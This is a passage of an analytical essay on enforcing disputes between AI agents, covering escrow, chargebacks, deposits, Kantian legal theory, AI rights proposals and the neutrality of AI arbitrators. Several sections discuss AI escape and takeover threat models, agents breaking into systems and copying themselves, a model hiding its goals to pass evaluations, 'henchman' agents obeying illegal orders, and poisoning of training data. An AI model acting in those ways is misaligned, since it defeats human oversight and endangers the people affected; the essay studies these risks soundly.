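| Transfer of a domain name | The company that registered the name | About two months from the complaint | The name | Money, and any other names |
| Withdrawal of access or credentials | A marketplace, computing host or AI developer | Seconds | What the agent does next through that provider | Losses that have already happened, and agents that can run elsewhere |

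Only the court order can take property that nobody set aside in advance. Suppose the badly cropped boxes ruined a training run that cost the buyer $40,000, and an arbitrator holds the seller liable for all of it. Escrow can return the $600, but the buyer needs a court that can seize the rest from the seller's bank account. The court addresses its order to the firm, so the order works even if the firm's agent ignores it.

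Escrow can enforce a ruling only while it still holds the money. For orders above $1,000, Stone's protocol gives human arbitrators 24 hours to rule and holds the money for 21 days, compared with seven days for smaller orders. A buyer that first trains its program in the fifth week would discover the bad boxes too late. A longer hold would help that buyer but would make every honest seller wait longer for its money.

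Withdrawing an agent's credentials is the fastest and least precise way to enforce a ruling. A marketplace can within seconds stop the seller's agent from trading, but that doesn't return the buyer's $600, and it may leave 300 other customers without their orders. The owner may also restart the agent under another name, or run a downloadable model on its own computers. If the marketplace cuts off the seller as soon as the buyer complains, it punishes the seller before anyone has ruled on the complaint.

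### Card disputes

Private rulings already take effect without a court in two large systems. The larger one handles disputed card payments through chargebacks, which take a payment back from the merchant. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025, updated June 2026) projects 286 million chargebacks worldwide this year, worth $36.9 billion. *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a report that Mastercard sponsored, puts the 2025 total at $34 billion. Mastercard sells tools for avoiding chargebacks, so it has some interest in making the problem look large.

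A customer first complains to the bank that issued the card. The bank investigates, may give the customer a temporary credit, and sends the dispute to the merchant through the card network. The merchant can accept the dispute or send evidence against it. If that doesn't settle the matter, the dispute becomes a formal chargeback. Merchants must accept these rules to take cards, so the banks don't need a merchant's consent each time they return a payment. A merchant who thinks the result is wrong can usually still sue the customer for the price.

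Chargebacks cost customers little but are expensive for everyone else. According to Mastercard, a chargeback costs a merchant an average of $128 in fees and internal costs, while the average chargeback for digital goods is $77. Even a merchant who is in the right may therefore do better to refund the money early. About 45% of chargebacks involve fraud, but that figure doesn't show how many reversals were wrong, because it includes both purchases by thieves, which should be refunded, and false complaints by cardholders about purchases they made themselves.

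AI agents will probably make these cases harder to judge. In the earlier example of the unwanted shirt, the bank would have to decide whether the user had authorised the purchase. Agents can also file complaints much faster than people, but each complaint still costs a US bank $9 to $10 to process. That is about a hundred times the value of a ten-cent purchase, so this system can't handle disputes over the smallest payments between agents one at a time.

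### Domain names

The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets trademark owners challenge the registration of domain names such as a misspelling of a well-known bank's name. Anyone who registers a .com address accepts the policy as part of the contract. The trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three people can then order the registration company to cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner. The company waits ten business days, then carries out the order unless the holder has gone to court.

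The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the busiest of the five bodies that hear domain name disputes, and has resolved more than 80,000 in 25 years. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) puts WIPO's 2025 caseload at 6,282, up from 6,168 the year before, including cases under similar policies for national domains. WIPO and its main competitor, FORUM, together issued 8,236 decisions in 2025. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that decisions across all five bodies fell very slightly, despite the record at WIPO.

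Panels can find that a trademark owner has abused the procedure, for example by trying to take a domain name it had failed to buy. Panels found abuse in only 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025 (Isenberg, 2025, *Domain Dispute Digest*). This is weak evidence that abuse is rare, because the trademark owner chooses which body hears the case, and a body that often criticised trademark owners might lose business.

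The UDRP works well because it settles a narrow question about a domain name, which the registration company can transfer without the holder's help. It would work even against an AI agent with no known owner. But it doesn't award damages. In one 2025 case that WIPO describes, the holder's use of a name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. If the money had been lost, transferring the name would not have recovered it, and the thief could have bought another name for a few dollars.

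Both systems depend on a company the loser can't avoid, either a bank or a domain registrar. Markets for AI agents could copy them wherever every payment passes through an intermediary that can return it. The x402 facilitator described earlier passes payments on and never returns them, so it would need a different design.

### What does a deposit deter?

Suppose the seller's agent puts up a deposit s, which the escrow holder will keep if an arbitrator finds a breach. If the agent gains g by breaking the contract and loses the deposit with probability p, its average net gain is g − p × s. The agent therefore loses on average by breaking the contract when p × s exceeds g.

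With s = $600 and p = 0.8, p × s is $480. Skipping the final check of the labels might save the seller $200, which isn't worth the risk. But delivering old images it has already sold to somebody else might save $550, which is worth the risk because it is more than $480.

The chance p that a seller who breaks the contract loses its deposit is lower than the arbitrator's accuracy, because the buyer must first notice the breach and file a claim. If the buyer notices 95% of breaches and files claims for 90% of those, and the arbitrator is right 94% of the time, p is only about 0.8. Wrong rulings against honest sellers also weaken the deterrent. If 10% of honest sellers lose their $600 deposits, a seller expects to lose $60 even if it keeps the contract. Breaking it then adds only $420 to the expected loss, which is too little to deter a gain of $450.

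A $600 deposit can't deter a breach that gains the agent more than $600, however reliable detection is. If the seller's agent can copy the buyer's customer list and sell it for $5,000, it will profit even if the escrow holder is certain to keep the deposit. At p = 0.8, the deposit would have to exceed $6,250, more than ten times the price of the images.

Carelessness is harder to deter than theft, because the harm it does can far exceed the money it saves. Suppose a $50 virus scan would remove a 1% chance that the seller's files cause the buyer a loss of $100,000. The scan prevents an expected loss of $1,000, but skipping it costs the seller an average of only $4.80 (1% × 0.8 × $600), so a seller with nothing else at stake will skip it. If the virus gets through, the deposit covers only 0.6% of the damage. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, in which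 people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it.

A single deposit may also fail to deter an agent that trades quickly. An agent that sells something every five minutes and leaves each order open for seven days has 2,016 open orders. If it can lose its $600 deposit only once, cheating every buyer out of 25 cents brings in $504, more than the expected loss of $480. A separate deposit for each order would solve this, but it would tie up about $1.2 million.

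Deposits therefore suit small, limited risks. For larger risks, the principal has to remain liable for losses above the deposit, or carry insurance if it is too poor to pay them. A deposit, like the losses from a war between states' cyber agents, deters only an agent that takes the loss into account.

### Could a nation of devils keep the law?

All these means of enforcement assume that somebody can withhold money, a name or a credential from the loser. A future AI agent might be able to ignore most rulings by breaking into the escrow holder's systems, copying itself to computers its owner doesn't control, and earning its own money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had at least some ability to do the first of these.

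In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that people don't have to be good for law to work. He wrote that the problem of founding a state can be solved "even for a nation of devils", as long as they are intelligent. Each devil wants everyone else to obey the law but secretly wants to exempt himself. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. For example, a devil who lends money and a devil who rents out houses may both support a court, because each wants it to make other devils pay.

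Bark (2025), in *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?*, doubts that this would work for devils who only calculate how to satisfy their needs. Bark argues that they would break the law if they had the slightest chance of escaping punishment, so enforcement would have to be nearly perfect and punishment very harsh. The deposit shows that this claim is too strong, since a devil with a 20% chance of escaping punishment will still keep the contract if breaking it gains him $200. But Bark's objection holds for a devil who could gain so much that no available penalty would outweigh it.

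Kant's remark also depends on two conditions. The devils need common laws for their own preservation, and their hostile intentions keep one another in check. An AI system that could survive without humans, and that humans could not restrain, would meet neither condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they say that a single AI system might come to dominate all the others, though they call this hard to predict. If there were many AI systems, they might need rules among themselves, but those rules would not have to protect humans, just as human laws against theft do not stop a farmer from taking his hen's eggs. AI systems might also inspect one another to check that they are keeping their promises, as Clifton suggested,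 but humans could not take part.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are legally required to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the humans to end up with almost all of the power, although nobody could predict when or how they would revolt.

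Their reply counts against the view that a legal order among AI systems would automatically protect people. Powerful people do obey courts that protect weaker people, but other powerful people usually back those courts. Powerful AI systems might back a court that protected only AI systems. The comparison with mice, however, doesn't settle what happens before AI systems become that strong. People, unlike mice, can run power stations, repair computers and switch AI systems off. As long as AI systems depend on people for such things, Kant's conditions may hold well enough for law to work.

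### Would legal rights give AI systems a reason to keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that have goals people don't want and are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not strong enough to be sure of winning a fight. Today the law lets a company delete or retrain such a system. The system can pursue its goals only if it prevents this, and the threat of legal punishment does little to deter it because it already expects the company to delete it.

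They treat humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. As in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

A contract not to fight would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. But a court could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such deal is worth 3 to each side, and that lawsuits remove the profit from breaking it. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. They would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, but would not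 give them rights to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private.

The total of 5,001 gives a deal ten years from now the same weight as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein say that giving later deals less weight would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but no number of deals is enough if the weight falls too quickly. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000. The same is true if, after each deal, there is a one in a thousand chance that the company will replace the system with a newer model. For trade to be worth more than attacking, that chance must be below six in ten thousand. A company that wanted peace on these terms would have to promise not to replace its systems casually, and the systems would have to believe the promise.

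Peace also depends on both sides expecting it. If an AI system expects people to attack, it does better to attack too, even when long-term trade would benefit everyone more. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think legal rights for AI systems would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. As evidence that trade promotes peace, they cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, and a trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about people, who have roughly equal abilities, but we can learn little from it about trade between humans and a far stronger AI system.

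The main objection, which Salib and Goldstein raise themselves, is that an AI system that could win a fight without losses and needed nothing from people would have no reason to trade. Rights could help it reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence.

They answer that even a much more capable system might want human labour. Suppose an hour of its time is worth $10,000 when it does research, and it needs an hour to repair a server that a person could repair in ten hours. It gains by hiring the person for anything less than $10,000. But the system no longer gains from hiring the person if it has enough capacity to do everything at once, or if the energy that keeps the person alive is worth more to it than the repair.

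They would also attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI system could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, and would have to disclose what it used its computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much a breach could help the system escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. This would deter small steps towards escape, but not a final step that put the system beyond the reach of every court, because no one could then impose the penalty. So the proposal might give people more time, but it is most convincing for systems they can still restrain.

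### Agents that obey the law by design

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would rather not rely on penalties. They want developers to build AI agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break important laws for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when obedience serves the principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police don't stop the car. A henchman would cheat whenever the gain was larger than the deposit.

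The agents would have legal duties but would not need rights. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an agent to a knife that could detect when someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require the knife to do so, and the person holding it would still be responsible for the attempted murder.

They think the case is strongest in government. In one of their scenarios, a president facing defeat orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and the agents hack his campaign bus and drive it off a bridge. Human officers might refuse such an order or reveal it, but AI henchmen would have no scruples about obeying.

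One objection is that many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and it is controversial whether AI systems know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues have a good answer for many cases. A law against fraud, for example, can forbid an agent from making false statements to obtain property, whatever its state of mind.

The more serious objection is that nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably. Salib and Goldstein make this point about AI goals in general. If training fails to give a system the goals its developer wants, it may also fail to give it respect for the law, so the agents most likely to defy a ruling may be those whose training failed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to use agents in government should first have to show that the agents obey the law. But an agent that passes such a test may behave differently afterwards. Salib and Goldstein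 describe an Anthropic experiment with a model that the researchers had deliberately given unwanted goals. The model planned to hide its real goal until it had passed every evaluation.

Many principals might also prefer a henchman, because an agent that refuses illegal orders is less useful to someone who wants to give them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for henchmen if the law allows them, and consider technical measures to keep such agents off large computing systems. Those measures would do little to stop a small model running on its owner's computer.

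Even a law-following agent might not pay after losing the dispute over the images. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of accidents and injuries, and leave open which other laws the agents should follow. Until a court confirms the arbitrator's $600 award, the duty to pay it comes from a contract. A firm that wants its agent to pay such awards promptly should therefore say so in the agent's instructions.

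## Can an AI system be a neutral judge?

Telling an agent to pay every award promptly makes sense only if the arbitrators are neutral. A neutral judge has no stake in the outcome, is independent of both parties, treats their arguments equally, and decides similar cases the same way.

Neutrality is different from accuracy. An AI judge that misreads one in ten of the labelled images is not very accurate, but it is neutral if its mistakes help the buyer as often as the seller. The seller's best inspector may never misread a box, yet the buyer has good reason to reject her as the judge. California law also defines a neutral arbitrator without mentioning accuracy. According to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), the arbitrator must be chosen jointly by both sides or appointed by a court, and must disclose anything that could reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality.

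The company that supplies an AI judge has customers and revenue, so it may have a stake in a dispute even though the system itself has no savings or relatives among the parties. Experiments can test how a model treats the parties' arguments, but its independence depends on who built it, chose it and pays for it.

### Do AI judges decide like cases alike?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment. Rewording GPT-4o's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

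In a later experiment, the same researchers compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. They varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law set a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the correct legal answer every time, according to Lawtee in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry*. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

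A judge like GPT-5 would make a charity pay a clear debt even if its work is admirable. Posner doubts that this is always a strength, since law students are just as rigid and few people would want them as judges. That may be a good reason to prefer experienced humans when a rule gives a harsh result. But bending the rule for likeable people is not neutral, because it treats parties with the same claim differently.

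Neither experiment tested a word like "defective" that the parties had left undefined. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) comes closer. It compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what is reasonable, the standard that courts use to interpret many contracts. The models' answers generally tracked the humans' but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A fixed rule about cropped boxes, for example, would ignore that a cropped box may be good enough for a program that counts cars but useless for one that finds their edges. A judge that called every cropped box defective would be consistent, but it would be wrong when the buyer only needed to count cars.

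The models were also more favourable than people to governments and corporations. The models might have been biased, or the people might have been biased against corporations. Either way, a household suing a shop would have reason to worry about the difference, whereas two firms of similar size would not.

Other studies found less consistency than Posner and Saran did. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) examined 15 models' judgments for unfair differences based on details of the parties and the procedure, including the characteristics of the human judge. Even with the models' randomness minimized, average inconsistency was over 15%, and 14 of the 15 models showed significant unfairness. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), the models' results varied from run to run. Prestige swayed them less than it sways people, but they had a stronger tendency to see victims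 as virtuous, which could matter in the dispute over the images because each firm sees itself as the victim.

All of these models are now old, except perhaps some of the 26. The perfect score also came from a case with a correct legal answer, so it is compatible with the other results. AI judges can be very consistent when the law is clear, but there is much less evidence that they are when it is unclear. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concluded that language models were not yet fit to interpret contracts and statutes for judges.

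### Can the parties sway an AI judge?

*UDA* (2025) found that when models compare pairs of answers, some tend to choose the first and others the second. If a judge rules for the seller when it reads the seller's argument first, and for the buyer when it reads the buyer's first, its ruling depends on the order of the arguments. A forum can easily check for this by running every case in both orders. When the two rulings differ, it should not issue either.

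Models can also have a bias linked to answer length, according to research reviewed in *Beyond the Surface* (2025). A human lawyer charges for every extra page, but an AI agent can write 300 pages for almost nothing. A limit on submissions, like the one in Stone's protocol, therefore helps keep the parties equal.

Emotional appeals seem to be less of a danger. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The defendants came from different backgrounds, and their statements varied in emotion. An emotional statement could backfire, because the simulated jurors sometimes took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The political outlook assigned to each juror strongly affected how severe it was. So whoever writes an AI judge's instructions may have more influence than anyone who argues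 before it, and both firms should be able to read those instructions before they agree to the judge.

Outsiders may also influence a model before any dispute begins. At a panel on AI and judging at Harvard Law School, a speaker described research by Google suggesting that people can cheaply plant false information in the material models learn from. Nobody would do this to win $600, but a trade association might do it to make a particular meaning of "defective" prevail in thousands of contracts.

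### When everyone uses the same company's model

Many models overrate their own work. *UDA* compared models' scores for their own answers with other judges' scores for the same answers. On one set of questions, the models' own scores ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

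*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same bias in models that judge descriptions of images. Every model tested favoured its own descriptions to some degree, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly and GPT-4o only a little. Qwen judges also favoured descriptions by other Qwen models in nine of 12 pairings.

An AI judge that rates answers from its own model family highly may be right that they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality. Several researchers now adjust for quality, and some still find favouritism. None of these studies had the models decide legal claims, so the size of the effect in arbitration is unknown.

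Suppose the buyer's agent and the judge run on the same company's model, and the seller's agent runs on a competitor's. The judge may rate the buyer's argument as slightly clearer and the buyer's reading of "defective" as slightly more natural. Nobody intended this, and the seller may never find out. If the seller switches to the same model, the judge no longer has a reason to prefer either side's style, so it treats them more equally.

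If the same company built the judge and both agents, the judge is likely to share the agents' blind spots. The company may also have a stake in some of the cases. For example, if the buyer says that its agent misunderstood a plain instruction, a ruling for the buyer could help it recover its loss from the company. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that private interests shape AI models. The company could benefit without tampering with any case, simply by training its model to be slow to blame AI systems.

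The company could also update the judge halfway through the 26,000 orders, and the same cropped box might then count as defective in March but not in April. The firms can avoid this by naming a particular version in their contract, as long as the company keeps that version available.

For most disputes about goods, two firms could reasonably accept a judge from the company that supplies both their agents. They should exclude any dispute in which that company might have to pay.

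### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The best-known AI judge in use leaves the final decision to a person. The AAA made its AI Arbitrator available in November 2025. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) describes how a case proceeds:

1. The parties submit position statements, exhibits and legal authorities.
2. The AI system extracts their claims and summarises the case.
3. Both parties check the summary and comment on it.
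4. Software checks for conflicts of interest, and a human arbitrator with training in the system joins the case.
5. The arbitrator considers the summary and the parties' comments, then has the system write a legal analysis and a draft award.
6. The arbitrator revises the draft, issues the award and is responsible for it.

The check in step 3 is a good idea because it lets each party correct a misunderstanding of its argument before anyone decides the case. A party that loses because the judge misunderstood its argument has a much stronger complaint than one that loses because the judge rejected it.

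The system handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, and both parties must choose to use it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) planned to extend it to other kinds of cases in 2026, but its *AI in Dispute Resolution* still gave the same limits in August. Dechert reports that the AAA considers the system unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. The two firms couldn't use it for their $600 dispute, although it might otherwise suit a disagreement over one word in a contract.

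The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). Its decisions should therefore be consistent with past awards, including any bias in them. If arbitrators had long favored builders over homeowners in close cases, the system could learn to do the same. Law360 (2025) points out that similar collections of simple, documents-only cases are hard to find in other fields, which may slow the system's expansion.

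The reported results are about speed and cost. In August the AAA reported savings of at least 35% in cost and up to 25% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, or 40% to 50%. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, has said that requests to use the system flooded in. The AAA does not seem to have published the number of awards, how often human arbitrators changed the draft, or how often each type of party won. Without those figures, nobody outside the AAA can tell whether the system is neutral or how much work the human does.

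### Must an arbitrator be human?

The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't specify whether an AI system can be an arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include letting a machine decide. But she questions whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved.

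According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator in France, and a French court could annul an award if AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator.

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the case in Mayer Brown's title, a medical clinic claimed that a health authority owed it 1.2 million Canadian dollars. A human arbitrator dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a deadline. None of the legal sources cited in his award existed. He said he had written the reasoning himself and then asked an AI tool to add sources, which he did not check. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision, annulled the award and told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. It compared AI tools to law clerks, who may help with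 a decision but may not make it.

That case was easy because the award cited fake sources. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if the award contained no such mistakes. As models invent fewer sources, the losing party will have less evidence that the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI.

A federal court in California could have considered the question in *LaPaglia v. Valve* but did not reach it. A customer of the video game company Valve lost an arbitration and asked the court to set the award aside, partly because, he argued, the arbitrator had used AI to write it. The award contained statements that nobody had made in evidence, such as one that Roblox, a children's game, had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk for the customer's lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph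 looked AI-generated, and it answered yes. Valve replied that this was the customer's only purported evidence, and that another arbitrator had recently punished the lawyer who represented him in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations.

In December 2025 the judge dismissed the case because the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000, as the court's jurisdiction required, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) explains. The dismissal therefore didn't resolve any question about AI arbitrators. The same threshold would keep most disputes over a $600 award out of federal court unless the court had another ground for jurisdiction, so state law and state judges may matter more for small cases.

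A California law enacted on 30 September 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI and requires them to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. The AAA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and an article in the Daily Journal argued that an early version would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. Later amendments removed some of that version's restrictions but kept the ban on delegation. It is unclear whether an arbitrator who asks an AI for a draft award and then revises it has delegated part of the decision.

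ComplexDiscovery notes that the bill does not specify what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule. Federal law may also override the bill. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because states may not interfere with the basic features of arbitration.

The California rule is about arbitrators who delegate their work. It does not clearly cover a case where two firms name an AI system as their judge from the start, since the system delegates nothing. If a court refused to treat the system's ruling as an award, the winner might still sue the loser for breaking a promise to accept the ruling. That would be slower than confirming an award, but the delay would matter little if the $600 was in escrow and the holder had already paid the winner.

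A legislature could also create a legal status for AI arbitrators. If it split personhood into parts, as Leibo and colleagues propose, it could let an AI system issue awards without letting it own property. The statute would need to name someone to answer for misconduct. A human arbitrator who takes a bribe can go to prison. The equivalent penalty for an AI system's misconduct would have to fall on whoever runs it.

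### Who chooses the judge?

Even a model that passed every test would not be a neutral judge if one party had picked it from 50 candidates because it usually agreed with that party. The same problem arises when a platform picks the judges. A marketplace that takes a commission from sellers has a reason to keep its best sellers happy, and it could do so without interfering in any case, by leaving a strict judge off its list.

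The AAA is a not-for-profit body with a long record, and there is no evidence that it has biased anything. But this one organisation supplies many steps in the process. Its software drafts arbitration clauses, the Legal Context Protocol lets agents accept them, another of its tools helps its staff to list suitable arbitrators, and the AI Arbitrator drafts the award. Because the AAA benefits commercially from being named in contracts, it has a reason to please whoever writes them, though no obvious reason to favour the buyer over the seller in a single case.

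The party that writes the contract is often a large company that goes to arbitration repeatedly. An online shop with a million sales contracts can switch to another forum if it dislikes the results, much as a trademark owner can choose who will hear a domain name dispute. A customer with one dispute in her life has no such influence. According to Bloomberg Government, lawyers for workers already consider employment arbitration tilted towards employers, for reasons unrelated to AI.

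A small bias would also be hard for the customer to detect. If sellers win 52% of cases that should split evenly, it takes about 2,500 cases to tell the bias from luck. The shop may have that many cases, but it would have no reason to complain because the bias favors it.

Parties that arbitrate often can also learn how to present a case. The AAA announced a Resolution Simulator for 2026 that uses the same engine as the AI Arbitrator and lets one party test its arguments before filing. The tool is open to both sides and could prevent hopeless lawsuits, but a company with 2,000 similar disputes can spread the cost of finding the most persuasive wording over all of them. Experienced lawyers also know which arguments a human judge favours, but they can't test 500 versions of a brief on that judge before filing.

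### Which remedies would work?

Random selection, which Stone's protocol uses, can't correct a biased list. If 80% of the judges on a list lean towards sellers, a random panel of three will have a majority that leans that way about 90% of the time. Larger panels increase that chance. Who controls the list therefore matters more than how the draw works, and neither frequent parties nor the platform should control it alone.

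Panels that mix different companies' models should reduce favouritism towards any one family. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Mixing works less well against biases that the models share. If most models favour corporations, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* suggests, a panel of three will probably do the same. *Who Judges Matters* also cites research in which judges favoured models that functioned like themselves, so models from different companies may still reach similar judgments.

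An AI judge's published reasons let a reader check whether the ruling fits the contract and earlier rulings, but they are poor evidence that the judge was unbiased. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant information to pairs of answers that AI models were judging, such as where an answer came from or when somebody wrote it. The models often changed their verdicts as a result, but their explanations rarely mentioned the added information. Information about ethnicity had almost no effect. Posner also worries that an AI judge's published reasons may not be its real ones, although he thinks this can be true of human judges too.

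A better test is for an auditor to rerun the case with the firms' names swapped, the order of their arguments reversed or a household in place of a corporation, and see whether the ruling changes. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who would remember the case. Being able to rerun cases is probably the strongest reason to think an AI system could become a more neutral judge than a person, but the forum has to give an independent auditor access to the exact model and instructions it uses. Publishing the results would also give the customer with one case some of the shop's knowledge.

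An appeal to a human can catch mistakes that several models share, but it helps only if the human decides the case afresh. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* cites an experiment in which the numbers on rigged dice influenced sentencing on identical facts, so a plausible ruling from an AI system could easily influence an appeal judge. The judge should therefore read the parties' arguments before reading the AI system's ruling. Parties will not appeal against a bias they haven't noticed, so a human should also review some cases at random.

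If an appeal to a person costs $300 but only one case in 20 is appealed, the average cost is $15 a case, which is bearable for a $600 order but not for a six-cent image. Posner wants a person to decide the close calls, so that people can argue about the decision afterwards. The meaning of "defective" is a close call, and the buyer and the seller may need to settle it only once. If a careful human ruling cost $2,600, it would add ten cents to each order when spread over their next 26,000 orders.

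## Does private arbitration supply the judge Kant required?

A careful ruling costs little per order when spread over 26,000 orders, but the arbitrator still needs authority over both firms. If courts enforce the awards, arbitration can largely supply the judge Kant required, at least between firms that agreed to it. Otherwise, the loser can ignore the ruling. Either way, arbitration does not bind people outside the agreement.

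### Why a court's ruling is final

In §48 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant calls the sentence of the supreme judge "irreversible", meaning that it binds even when it is mistaken. If a court decides that the buyer owes the $600, the buyer has to pay even if nearly every expert on labelled images thinks the court has misread the contract. If only correct rulings were binding, the loser would have to decide whether a ruling was correct before obeying it, and each party would again be following its own judgment. This is why finality has to come from public authority, as Ripstein argues. Appeals only postpone the problem, because some court has to be the last, and that court can be wrong too.

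Kant compares the three powers of a state to the steps of a logical argument. The law is the general premise, the executive's command brings an action under it, and the verdict is the conclusion about the particular case. A verdict therefore has no more authority than the law it applies.

The judge need not be a permanent official. In §49, Kant writes that the people should judge one another through fellow citizens whom they choose, even for a single case, as in a jury. A juror is a private person before and after the trial and probably knows less law than most arbitrators, but she has authority because the public gave her the task. An arbitrator also decides a single case, but he was appointed by the two firms rather than the public.

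### Arbitration without courts

Suppose there are no courts, and the two firms have only their contract, an arbitrator and money in escrow. By Kant's standard, they would need a law made in everyone's name, a ruling that binds the losing firm whether or not it agrees, enforcement that neither firm controls, and authority over people who never consented.

The law the arbitrator applies is already a problem. Kant argues in §46 that someone who decides something for another person could always be wronging him, but that people cannot wrong themselves through a law they all make for everyone. The firms could tell the arbitrator to apply Ontario's law on sales, which a legislature made for everyone in Ontario. But without a court, that law would bind them only because they had chosen it, just as a trade association's rulebook would.

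Private arbitration would not supply the judge Kant required even if everyone used the same clause. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant distinguishes between all individuals separately wanting to live under law and all of them wanting it together, and he thinks a common will requires the second. Ten thousand buyers who each accept the same arbitration clause have made ten thousand separate bargains without making a law for one another.

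The firms promised to obey the ruling, so a loser that refuses to pay breaks its word. But the promise is itself a contract whose meaning the firms can dispute. The buyer might say, for example, that the arbitrator was authorized to count bad labels but not to decide which kinds of label are bad. If the arbitrator settles this, he judges the extent of his own power. If the buyer settles it, the buyer can escape any ruling it dislikes. The firms could appoint a second arbitrator, but only by making another promise. Ripstein sees the same difficulty in agreements for mutual protection, since without a public remedy nobody can enforce the promise of help either.

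Escrow does better on enforcement, because neither firm controls the holder. But the holder is a private company too, and if it keeps the $600, the firms need somebody else to make it pay.

Arbitration without courts has no authority over people who never consented to it, such as the woman who said a thief had taken her diamond.

### Can public law make an arbitrator a judge?

Ripstein points out that a private association has only the powers its members give it. This leads to an argument against treating any arbitrator as Kant's judge. Before signing the contract, neither firm had the power to settle the dispute for both of them, or to take the other's money by force based on its own opinion. They can't give an arbitrator a power that neither of them had, and having more firms sign the contract would not change that.

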